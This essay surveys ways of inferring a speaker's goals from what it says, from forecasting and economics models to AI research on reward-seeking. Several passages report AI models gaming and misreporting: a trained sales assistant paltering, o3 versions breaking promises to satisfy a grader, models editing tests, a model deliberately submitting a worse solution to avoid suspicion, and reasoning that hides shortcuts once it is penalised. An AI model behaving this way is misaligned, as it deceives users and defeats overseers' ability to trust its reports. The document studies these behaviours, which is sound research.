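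The results under different instructions are the best reason to trust the method, because the researchers knew which goal they had given each model. It is less certain how well the formula describes the models' choices. Its predictions for answers that Murthy and colleagues had held back had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. But almost any sensible description would beat random weights, and the researchers did not compare the formula with one that had fewer or different goals.

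The three weights must add up to 1 whatever the speaker's actual goal, so a model that chose the reply it expected a grader to prefer would still receive weights for informing, kindness and self-presentation. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be the goals that best describe language models. The method also depends on having a short list of possible replies. When the researchers tried having models write their own alternatives, smaller models failed to produce lists covering the full range from bad to good.

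### Claims and beliefs

If a speaker is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, his claims should have little connection with his beliefs. Liang and colleagues turn this into a number called the *Bullshit Index*. For each of many statements, they record the probability p that a language model gives to its being true and whether the model claims that it is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

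where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose a shop assistant thinks that four products have a 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% chance of being waterproof, and a customer asks about each:

| Assistant's answers, in that order | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.95 | 0.05 |
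| No, no, yes, yes | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | Undefined | None |

The first assistant is honest and the second lies systematically, but both have the same low index because their claims depend equally closely on their beliefs. The sign of the correlation distinguishes them. The last assistant says yes whatever he believes, which makes him the clearest case of indifference by Stokke and Fallis's test, but he has no index because a correlation can't be calculated when the answers never vary.

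Liang and colleagues used the index to study what happens when developers train a model to satisfy its users. In their Marketplace test, a model plays a sales assistant for an online shop. The customer can see the prices of three products and asks which of them has some essential feature. The model has a list of the products' features. The researchers varied what this list contained for the cheapest product: it had the feature, it lacked the feature, or the list did not specify. Another AI model then read each reply and judged what the assistant had claimed. These are the shares of replies in which Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature:

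| What the assistant's list showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The older Llama-2-7b changed similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the list did not specify whether the product had the feature and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the product lacked it.

Before training, Llama-3-8b was 7.4 times as likely to say "yes" when the product had the feature as when it lacked it. After training, the ratio was only 1.4, so a "yes" had become weak evidence that the product had the feature. But customers liked the trained assistant better, at least before they had used what they bought, and more than 80% of its replies received the top satisfaction rating.

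In one conversation, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The untrained model correctly named the two that had one. The trained model recommended the cheapest vacuum, saying it "may meet your requirement", and praised its price and bagless design. Its list did not specify what filter that vacuum had. Liang and colleagues count this as paltering. On their measure of how well the purchase turned out, a paltering reply was associated with a loss to the buyer of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after.

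The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still knew the truth but had become less committed to reporting it. That conclusion depends on how they measured belief. They asked the model whether the product had the feature, told it to answer only "1" for yes or "2" for no, and used the probability of the first symbol of its answer. The model could not answer "the list doesn't specify", which was the correct belief in a third of the cases in the controlled test, but the judge who classified the claims could choose "uncertain". An honest assistant's claim and belief could therefore differ just because the two questions offered different answers.

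Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. As with Ren and colleagues' neutral questions, the training could also have affected the answers to the belief question. If it had taught the model to say yes to every question about a product, claim and belief would have risen together, and a model with no regard for the truth could have appeared to believe its false claims.

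The figures in the table do not have this weakness, because the researchers gave the model the facts. They show that the trained assistant's claims depended much less on the information it was given, whatever it believed. To learn this about a speaker outside an experiment, an observer would need to know what information the speaker had.

The index is also hard to interpret when a model's beliefs hardly vary. Liang and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in a second test, where the assistant promotes something with a known drawback, such as a risky investment fund. The indices were 0.987 and 0.952, close to the maximum. (The correlations printed beside them, −0.13 and −0.48, would give much lower indices and seem to be ten times too large.) But the test included only cases in which the drawback was real. If a model was nearly certain of the drawback every time, its beliefs barely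 varied, so its claims had little to correlate with, and the index would be high even if the model usually mentioned the drawback.

A low index also doesn't rule out an intention to mislead. Mary believed what she said when she misled her listener by saying that Valentino had been ill for two weeks. A speaker who always misleads in this way, called paltering, can have an index close to zero, so Liang and colleagues also had an AI judge look for paltering directly. The human raters they used to check the judge hardly agreed with each other about which replies were paltering. Their agreement was 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

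## When does a record of statements fail to reveal the goal?

More data would fix some problems with these methods. Twenty years of budget forecasts are compatible with a wide range of cost ratios, and two hundred years would narrow that range. Other problems would remain no matter how long the record was, because speakers with different objectives can say exactly the same things.

An objective is *identifiable* if an observer could recover it from enough of the available observations. For example, the reviewer who truthfully publishes one result a day might report successes nine times in ten. He may be an informer whose device works 90% of the time, or a persuader who publishes a failure on one day in ten, chosen at random, whatever the device's true success rate. Both explanations give the same probability to every possible series of reports, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at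 1 however many reports the observer sees.

An observer who knows that the device works 60% of the time can tell the two apart, because an informer's reports would settle at 60%. Whether an observer can identify the objective therefore depends on what they know besides the statements.

### Doublespeak

Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, study listeners who hear endless messages and still cannot work out whom to believe. Imagine an investor who wants to know whether a company is sound. Each week her adviser privately receives a piece of news that has a 75% chance of pointing the right way, and then sends her a "1" for sound or a "0" for unsound. An honest adviser passes on what the news suggests. A malevolent one, who plans to trade against her, sends the opposite. A promoter, who wants her to buy in any case, ignores the news and sends a "1" three times out of four. In the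 long run, these are the shares of 1s she will see:

| Adviser | Company is unsound | Company is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 25% | 75% |
| Malevolent | 75% | 25% |
| Promoter | 75% | 75% |

Suppose she knows that her adviser is either honest or malevolent, and the messages settle at 25% zeros and 75% ones. Either the company is sound and he is honest, or it is unsound and he is flipping every message, and further messages cannot help her decide which.

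What she concludes depends on what she believed at the start. If λ was her probability that the adviser is honest, and ω her probability that the company is sound, Bayes' rule gives

P(sound) = ωλ / (ωλ + (1 − ω)(1 − λ)).

If she began with ω at 50% and λ at 80%, she ends up 80% confident in the company. A neighbour who began with the same opinion of the company but only 20% trust in the adviser ends up 20% confident after reading the same messages. The messages don't change how much either of them trusts the adviser.

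Cheng and Hsiaw call this *doublespeak*. The sender misreports what they know, and their messages form the same long-run pattern that another kind of sender would produce if the truth were different. Cruder distortion can be detected from the long-run pattern. If an adviser changed one 0 in five to a 1, the share of 1s would be 80% for a sound company and 40% for an unsound one. An investor who knew that some advisers did this could tell from either figure what kind of adviser it was and whether the company was sound. In the model, listeners always learn the truth eventually unless some kind of sender uses doublespeak or sends pure noise.

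The result assumes that there is one unchanging fact with two possible values, that lying carries no penalty, and that listeners know how reliable the adviser's news is and act before they discover the truth. Doublespeak works only if listeners think the sender might be honest, since otherwise they would ignore the message. Malevolent advisers are unusual, because few speakers want their audience to be wrong whatever the truth is. Promoters are more familiar, and Cheng and Hsiaw's examples include doctors who take money from drug companies and prescribe expensive brands while claiming to act in their patients' interest.

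To break the tie, the investor needs other evidence. If the company collapses, she knows that an adviser who sent 75% ones was not honest. A second adviser whose motives she doesn't know may not help. If each adviser is either honest or malevolent, two who agree are the same kind, but she can't tell which. Letting listeners pay to check the facts doesn't stop doublespeak either, because only those who are still unsure will pay, and the adviser can go on misleading the rest. Concern for his reputation can deter him, but in some cases it leaves no equilibrium in which his messages are informative.

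### Different costs, the same forecasts

Elliott and colleagues worked out a forecaster's costs from how often her forecasts were too high. Applied to the bakery manager, their method assumes that the hundredth unsold loaf costs as much as the first. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, asked what forecasts can reveal without such an assumption. They supposed that the observer knows the probability the forecaster assigns to every outcome, which is a large advantage.

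Let the manager bake q loaves when demand turns out to be y. Her cost is

(1 − α) · [ψ(q) − ψ(y)] if q is too high, and α · [ψ(y) − ψ(q)] if q is too low,

where ψ is any function that increases with the number of loaves. Elliott and colleagues' version has ψ(y) = y. If F is again the probability that demand falls below q, she should now stop adding loaves when

(1 − α) · ψ′(q) · F = α · ψ′(q) · (1 − F).

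The slope ψ′(q) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving F = α. Her forecasts reveal α but nothing about ψ.

This matters because ψ can reverse the conclusion about which error she fears. Say α is one half, so she always bakes the median, and demand one day is 100 loaves. Baking 200 loaves and baking none are errors of the same size, but their costs can differ widely:

| ψ(y) | Cost of baking 200, relative to baking none |
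|---|---|
| √y | 0.4 |
| y | 1 |
| y² | 3 |
| y³ | 7 |

Managers with any of these costs would bake the same number of loaves every day.

Lieli and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the IMF's forecasts of the French budget deficit. They estimated α with five versions of ψ and got values from 0.33 to 0.46, none significantly different from one half. If ψ(y) = y, this suggests that the IMF minded both kinds of error about equally. With other versions, the same forecasts are consistent with a forecaster who worries much more about overestimates, or much more about underestimates. Elliott and colleagues' conclusions about other countries depend on the same assumption, that the loss from an error does not vary with the size of the deficit. Monostoriné Grolmusz (2023), in *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions*, writes that without this assumption, identification "completely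 breaks down".

Forecasters who report the average of the outcomes they expect are easier to tell apart. Squared error is one of the Bregman losses, a large family of penalties for error that all make the average the best forecast. Lieli and colleagues proved that an observer can distinguish between these losses if forecasters may report only outcomes that could occur. For example, two forecasters might both report a 50% chance of rain. If they had to choose between "rain" and "dry", one might say "rain" whenever the chance is above 34%, and the other only when it is above 66%. Stock analysts face a similar restriction when they have to say "buy", "hold" or "sell".

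The restriction does not help with the bakery managers, who would still all choose the same answer, but such cases are exceptional. Lieli and colleagues showed that an observer could distinguish almost all loss functions, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all", if she saw forecasts made with enough different beliefs and enough different sets of permitted answers. The exceptions include the loss function that Elliott and colleagues used. Real records also rarely contain enough variety to meet these conditions.

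### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Computer scientists study a more general version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a system learns the behaviour that earns the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The observer lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and where those actions lead. She assumes that the behaviour she sees is the best possible, and looks for rewards under which no other behaviour would have earned more.

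An observer usually finds too many rewards that fit the behaviour. If a waiter recommends the fish every night, he might get a reward of 1 for selling fish and 0 for selling soup, but rewards of 100 and 99 would fit as well. So would a reward of zero for everything, since every behaviour would then earn the same. Ng and Russell call this *degeneracy*. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which gives a single answer but not necessarily the true one.

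Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward would not change what the waiter wants. The ambiguity is more serious if he could be earning a commission on the fish, clearing the kitchen's stock or pleasing customers who happen to like fish. All three motives predict the same recommendation tonight but would lead to different ones if the commission ended or the stock ran out, so watching him in other circumstances can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity for agents whose choices are partly random, such as the speaker in the Rational Speech Act model.

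An observer may not need to resolve all the ambiguity about a communicator's goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats ambiguity as a problem only when it affects what someone wants to do with the inferred reward. A diner deciding whether to trust a waiter has to consider the reasons for his recommendation, but someone who just wants to predict tomorrow's recommendation can ignore them if nothing in the restaurant has changed.

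### When the speaker might be irrational

These methods assume that the waiter is good at getting what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which is the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour π:

p(R) = π.

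The observer sees only π. For any reward at all, some planner would turn it into that behaviour, so the behaviour by itself cannot rule out any reward. Consider a doctor who always tells her patients the truth:

| What she wants | How she goes about it |
|---|---|
| Well-informed patients | Competently |
| Misinformed patients | By always doing the opposite of what would work |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit |

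Watching her with more patients will not help, because each explanation predicts everything she will ever say.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not justify rejecting the incompetent deceiver as too complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. The program for the incompetent deceiver is hardly longer than the one for the competent truth-teller, because it only adds two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner. The program for habit may be shorter than either, because it needs no real goal. An account with a realistic mixture of human goals and biases will be longer than the program for habit. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language, and some languages would favour the right answer.

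People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. An observer who makes those assumptions can safely dismiss the idea that a doctor is trying to deceive every patient and always failing. Milder cases are harder to judge, such as whether a forecaster who is too pessimistic every year is cautious or mistaken, or whether a chatbot that agrees with users' errors has learned to seek approval or is bad at noticing errors. In such cases, the observer's conclusion about the objective depends on what she assumes about competence.

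### Recovering a language model's reward

Researchers can test these methods on language models whose training reward they know. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, then tried to reconstruct the reward from what the models wrote. The reconstructed rewards separated toxic from harmless sentences with accuracies of 84% and 89%. On one test, training on the original reward reduced the smaller model's probability of producing toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the reconstructed reward instead reduced it to 6.2%.

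Joselowitz and colleagues gave the method pairs of outputs, a harmless one from the trained model and a toxic one from the untrained model, so the data already contained the contrast it was meant to find. Even so, the method did not find a unique answer. Eight versions of the smaller model's reward did similarly well, though some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength because it gives developers a range of plausible interpretations to choose from.

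Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, did not need to label the outputs as good or bad. They compared a model's answers before and after training, on the principle that training makes well-rewarded answers more common. In the standard theory,

reward = k · log(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for each question,

where k depends on how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. They taught a network to pick out the trained model's answer from among several by the untrained one, and used the network's scores as the reconstructed reward.

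They tested this on Llama-2-7B with five known rewards. The rank correlation between the real and reconstructed rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the lowest figure, but its results show that 0.89 is the highest.) They then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to the originals' in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the two were almost equally good.

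An observer who has copies of a model from before and after training can therefore recover a reward that reproduces most of the change, but it may not be the reward that caused it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same behaviour. For example, the models that learned to follow hints in arithmetic were rewarded only for correct answers, but a reward reconstructed from their outputs would probably include a bonus for agreeing with the hint. That reward would predict the models' behaviour well without being the one used to train them.

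Bayesian versions of the method at least measure the ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability for each possible reward instead of choosing one, so the observer can tell from a wide spread that many rewards fit. But the estimate covers only rewards built from the features she has chosen to consider. If the real reward depends on something else, she could get a narrow spread around a wrong answer.

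### A persuader who is right

A company that makes seat belts and a safety researcher with nothing to sell would both tell the public that seat belts save lives. When the facts favour a persuader, his best strategy may be to report them fully, as the dealer with a grade 5 car does when he shows his certificate.

Persuaders with less favorable facts to report, such as the dealer with a grade 2 car, may have to be just as honest when their audience can check. An observer who saw only the certificates could not have distinguished these dealers from people who enjoy informing the public.

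Finding out later that a speaker was right does not necessarily reveal the speaker's goal. Suppose the investor's adviser is either honest or a promoter, and she starts out 80% confident that he is honest and 50% confident that the company is sound. When the share of ones in his messages settles at 75%, her trust in him falls to 67%, because a promoter always produces that pattern and an honest adviser does so only if the company is sound. If the company then proves sound, her trust returns to 80% but goes no higher, since a promoter would also have been right.

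Believing a persuader does no harm while his claims are true. But the listener may take his accurate record as proof that he aims to be accurate, and keep believing him after the facts no longer support his position. To learn more about his goal, she needs to see what he says when the facts change, or when someone changes what he stands to gain.

### Believing one's own case

Some methods look for a gap between what a speaker believes and what he says, but there may be no gap if the speaker has deceived himself. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that natural selection may favour self-deception because a liar risks giving himself away, whereas someone who believes his own false claims can mislead others sincerely.

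A man who sells water filters might come to believe that they prevent illness, mainly because believing it makes his job easier. Ren and colleagues' neutral questions would show that he means what he says, and his Bullshit Index would be close to zero, because his objective has shaped his beliefs and he states them honestly.

One objection is that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, so self-deception may do little to keep a liar from being caught. Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel point to other benefits. A sincere speaker doesn't have to keep track of two versions of the facts, and people usually forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie.

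Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's *argumentative theory* offers a less sinister explanation for one-sided thinking. They propose that human reasoning evolved mainly for making arguments to convince others and judging the arguments others make. This would explain why people so easily find reasons for what they already think and overlook reasons against it. This bias need not do much harm in a group whose members disagree, because people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own. A juror who argues only for acquittal may therefore help the jury reach the truth. Her written arguments might look just like those of Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who had sold his conclusion to the highest bidder, but unlike him, she should change her mind when she hears a good enough reply.

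Comparing many people can reveal an influence that is invisible in one person's statements. If people who sell water filters have much more faith in them than plumbers who know the same facts, the sellers' interests are a plausible cause. But the belief may have come first. People who believe in water filters are presumably more willing to take a job selling them, just as some analysts choose to cover companies they already like.

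### Accusing someone of not seeking the truth

Because different motives can look alike in so many ways, an observer who accuses speakers of bad motives will often be wrong. In the earlier example, one reviewer in a hundred was a persuader. A listener who knew nothing about the device and accused every reviewer with ten favourable reports in a row would be wrong nine times out of ten.

Accusing an opponent of not caring about the truth can also be a persuader's tactic. A debater who is losing on the evidence can use it to shift the argument to his opponent's character. Her record of statements fits several motives, so neither she nor anyone else can disprove the accusation.

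For this reason, some people think one should never accuse a speaker of not seeking the truth. They accept that a listener may privately judge how much a speaker cares about the truth and discount what he says accordingly. In public, they would rather say that he is wrong, or, if they believe it, that he is misleading people or lying. "You aren't seeking the truth" could mean any of these, which makes it hard to answer. It also encourages onlookers to dismiss everything the speaker says. People seldom say it about themselves, and saying it about someone else flatters the accuser by implying that he is more honest.

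Others reply that "you're wrong" doesn't answer a speaker whose every statement is true. They object to the reviewer who publishes only successes because he selects them, and a reader who cannot test the device needs to know this. People who notice the selection but don't mention it protect only themselves. Accusing the reviewer openly also gives him a chance to explain, which he doesn't get if readers silently stop believing him.

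Much of the disagreement disappears if the accuser describes what the speaker did and leaves out why. Telling a reviewer "You ran ten tests and left out the four failures" warns other readers about the selection, and the reviewer can answer by producing his records. Such a charge is also riskier to invent than one about motive, because the records could disprove it. But a reader who has seen only the published reports doesn't know about the failures, and so can't make the charge.

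## What does changing a speaker's incentives reveal?

A reader who can't obtain the missing records may still be able to change what the speaker stands to gain. If two goals have led to the same statements so far, the reader can tell them apart only in a case where they would lead to different ones. The reader can try to create such a case by changing the incentives, then see which goal the speaker's statement fits.

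Suppose a restaurant serves only fish and soup, and a waiter recommends the fish on 90% of nights. He may think it is the better dish, or he may earn a commission on it, and watching him for another year won't show which. Now suppose the owner moves the commission to the soup. A waiter who follows the commission will recommend soup on 90% of nights, while one who follows his own taste will still recommend it on only 10%. A soup recommendation is therefore nine times as likely if the waiter follows the commission, and two soup recommendations are 81 times as likely.

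This method works only if nothing else changes. If the fish was going off that week, an honest waiter would have switched too. The waiter also has to know about the new commission but not realise that it is a test, or he may recommend whatever he thinks the owner wants him to. When these conditions hold, comparing the same waiter before and after the change avoids a weakness of comparing the Federal Reserve with commercial forecasters, who differ in more than their incentives.

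### Setting the grader against everyone else

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Axel Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents the best-developed test of this kind for AI systems. A model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

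Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This includes a model that seeks the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself, but not one that earns high scores by habit, without any notion of a grader. Reward-seeking can also vary with the setting. A model might think about graders while writing code, where its work was often tested during training, but not in ordinary conversation.

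The restaurant owner changed the commission itself. Højmark and colleagues changed only what a model believed about its grader. They chose matters of programming style in which neither option is correct. To build a list in the language Python, for example, a programmer can write a loop or a one-line expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks:

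| What the model follows | First copy writes | Second copy writes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | Comprehensions | Loops | Positive |
| The users | Loops | Comprehensions | Negative |
| Neither | Its usual mixture | Its usual mixture | Zero |

The gap is R₁ − R₂, where R is the share of a copy's answers that use comprehensions. A model that already writes comprehensions 98% of the time has little room to write more, so the researchers mostly compared the log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), instead of the raw shares.

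They repeated this with two other style choices, and with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users. A fictional European law on coding style served as a control, since such a law gives a model little reason to change the code it writes.

### Why not just tell the model?

Models would probably not have believed the grader's preferences if they had simply been written into the prompt, which would have been much easier, because the claims were false and often absurd, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on loops. A model might also have recognised the test. When Højmark and colleagues tried stating the preferences openly, one model sided with the users, as a loyal model would, but its reasoning was that graders would reward it for doing so.

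They therefore gave the model the beliefs through further training. Another AI model wrote about 4,600 documents for each authority, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, all set in a world where the belief was true. In one, a transcript of a company meeting, OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotation marks "a commitment". The documents were meant to avoid showing an AI model following a preference, because the model under test could then have simply imitated it.

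An early version of the experiment failed because it changed the model's beliefs about only one authority at a time. The researchers had trained the model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that European law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users could learn what the grader likes, infer that users like it too, and follow the grader's preference without seeking reward. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences rules out this inference.

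### Does the test find goals that are already known?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose goals they had chosen. They trained one version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the test correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please every time. The version trained to please the grader, for example, had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour when users wanted the opposite.

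On three longer sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers explain that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its new goal less thoroughly than the other two, though training had still moved it towards the users. These explanations are plausible, but someone who did not know the right answer would have drawn the wrong conclusion about this model. The test is therefore more reliable for measuring how a model has changed than for determining which authority it puts first. The documents about one authority may also have been more convincing than those about another, which would bias the apparent ranking of authorities but not the comparison between two versions of a model.

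The planted goals were probably shallow too, because the training that produced them was brief. A test that detects them could still miss a goal formed over months of reinforcement learning.

### What happened to o3

In the main experiment, Højmark and colleagues used four versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of a training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so none of the four was the product that OpenAI released. The researchers retrained 36 copies of each version to cover every style, pair of authorities and direction.

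Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets and uncertain on the other two. The gaps between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later versions were just better at absorbing documents, because that improvement should have widened all the gaps.

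A preference for comprehensions is harmless, so the researchers ran a further test about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

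| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by 68 for the late version. The copy that kept its promise 91% of the time had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so its apparent honesty went against what it took to be its developers' wishes.

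Before it read any documents, the late version already broke the promise at a rate close to this 87%. A strong habit of finishing tasks could explain that figure, but not why the rate fell to 9% when the model's beliefs about the grader changed. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they all discussed honesty and so brought it to mind. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

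### Models that had learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models trained by Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded the models for code that passed automatic tests, and both had learned to pass by editing the tests. This is *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task. It does not necessarily involve reward-seeking, because a model could learn one trick without learning to seek high scores from graders in general.

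The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. This is consistent with Redwood Research's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b had become reward-seeking faster. Because the documents about comprehensions and loops never mentioned editing tests, the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than a trick.

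The reverse inference, that a model that doesn't cheat isn't seeking reward, is weaker. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a test by the security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. Low rates are good for users, but they don't show why a model refrained, because a reward-seeker that expected its grader to punish cheating would also have a low rate.

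### How far the result extends

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo is not a reward-seeker, as vigji concludes. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the recipe did not suit it. A model can also recall a planted belief perfectly when asked about it and still fail to use it in a complicated task.

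The test covers only the authorities its designers thought to include. A model that follows the grader over users might follow a third authority, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, over both. The tasks were also mostly short programming exercises, whereas a hidden goal could do the most damage in long projects.

The method depends on the model not detecting that someone has edited its beliefs. The most serious worry is that a more capable future model might notice the edit and hide its preferences. Højmark and colleagues found no clear case of a model doubting its planted beliefs, but models already suspect other kinds of tests. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 84% of attempts at one particular test, depending on the model, compared with 5% to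 24% in real programming work.

A model's stated reasons for behaving well can be as ambiguous as its behaviour. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Google model of that name deciding against an act of sabotage because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that behaved well only when it expected people to see what it did might reason the same way.

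### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If a program learns the wrong rule, developers usually add training examples in which that rule fails. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but had learned only to run to the right. Putting the coin in different places during training would correct this. But a model that tries to work out what the grader wants will fetch the coin wherever it is, so as long as it guesses correctly, it will avoid penalties however much the tasks vary.

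More varied training might even help such a model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the reason. Suppose that a habit suited to one kind of task starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and that both earn full marks. Training lasts for 20 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task, and each round doubles the weight of any strategy that succeeds in it. Reward-seeking succeeds in every round, but each habit succeeds only in rounds with its own kind of task:

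| Kinds of task | Doublings for each habit | Doublings for reward-seeking | Habit : reward-seeking at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 : 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 1 : 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 : 33 |

Training never separates the two strategies when there is only one kind of task, but with four kinds, the rare strategy wins because it is practiced on all of them. *Physics of RL* finds something similar in its own toy model: reward-seeking takes over if the tasks are varied enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety this requires.

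This argument assumes that habits do not carry over from one kind of task to another, but some obviously do. Reading the question carefully helps on almost every task and has nothing to do with graders, and the same is true of sincerely wanting to do what the user asked. More varied training should favour these habits too, so the argument explains why general strategies would beat narrow ones but not why reward-seeking would beat other general strategies. For reward-seeking to win, the grader's verdict and the user's wishes must differ on at least some tasks, such as when a model is rewarded for passing tests that it can edit.

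### Can one just read its reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it would be much easier than training dozens of copies. The reasoning is sometimes very frank. In one example from the promise experiment, the late version of o3 considered admitting that it could not finish the task honestly, concluded that the grader would not count that as a pass, and made the promise with the stated intention of breaking it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

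But models leave things out of their written reasoning. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least 7% of the transcripts contained such an action without mentioning the grader. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

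Exame describes an earlier Anthropic experiment that measured such omissions using hints similar to those in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic questions. The researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. However, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, whose work Exame also summarises, found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

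### What happens when the reasoning affects the score

A developer who sees a model planning to cheat may want to penalise the plan. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

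If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any product, but the conflict principle applies here too, because once the grader marks the reasoning, the reasoning becomes another statement chosen for its effect on the grader.

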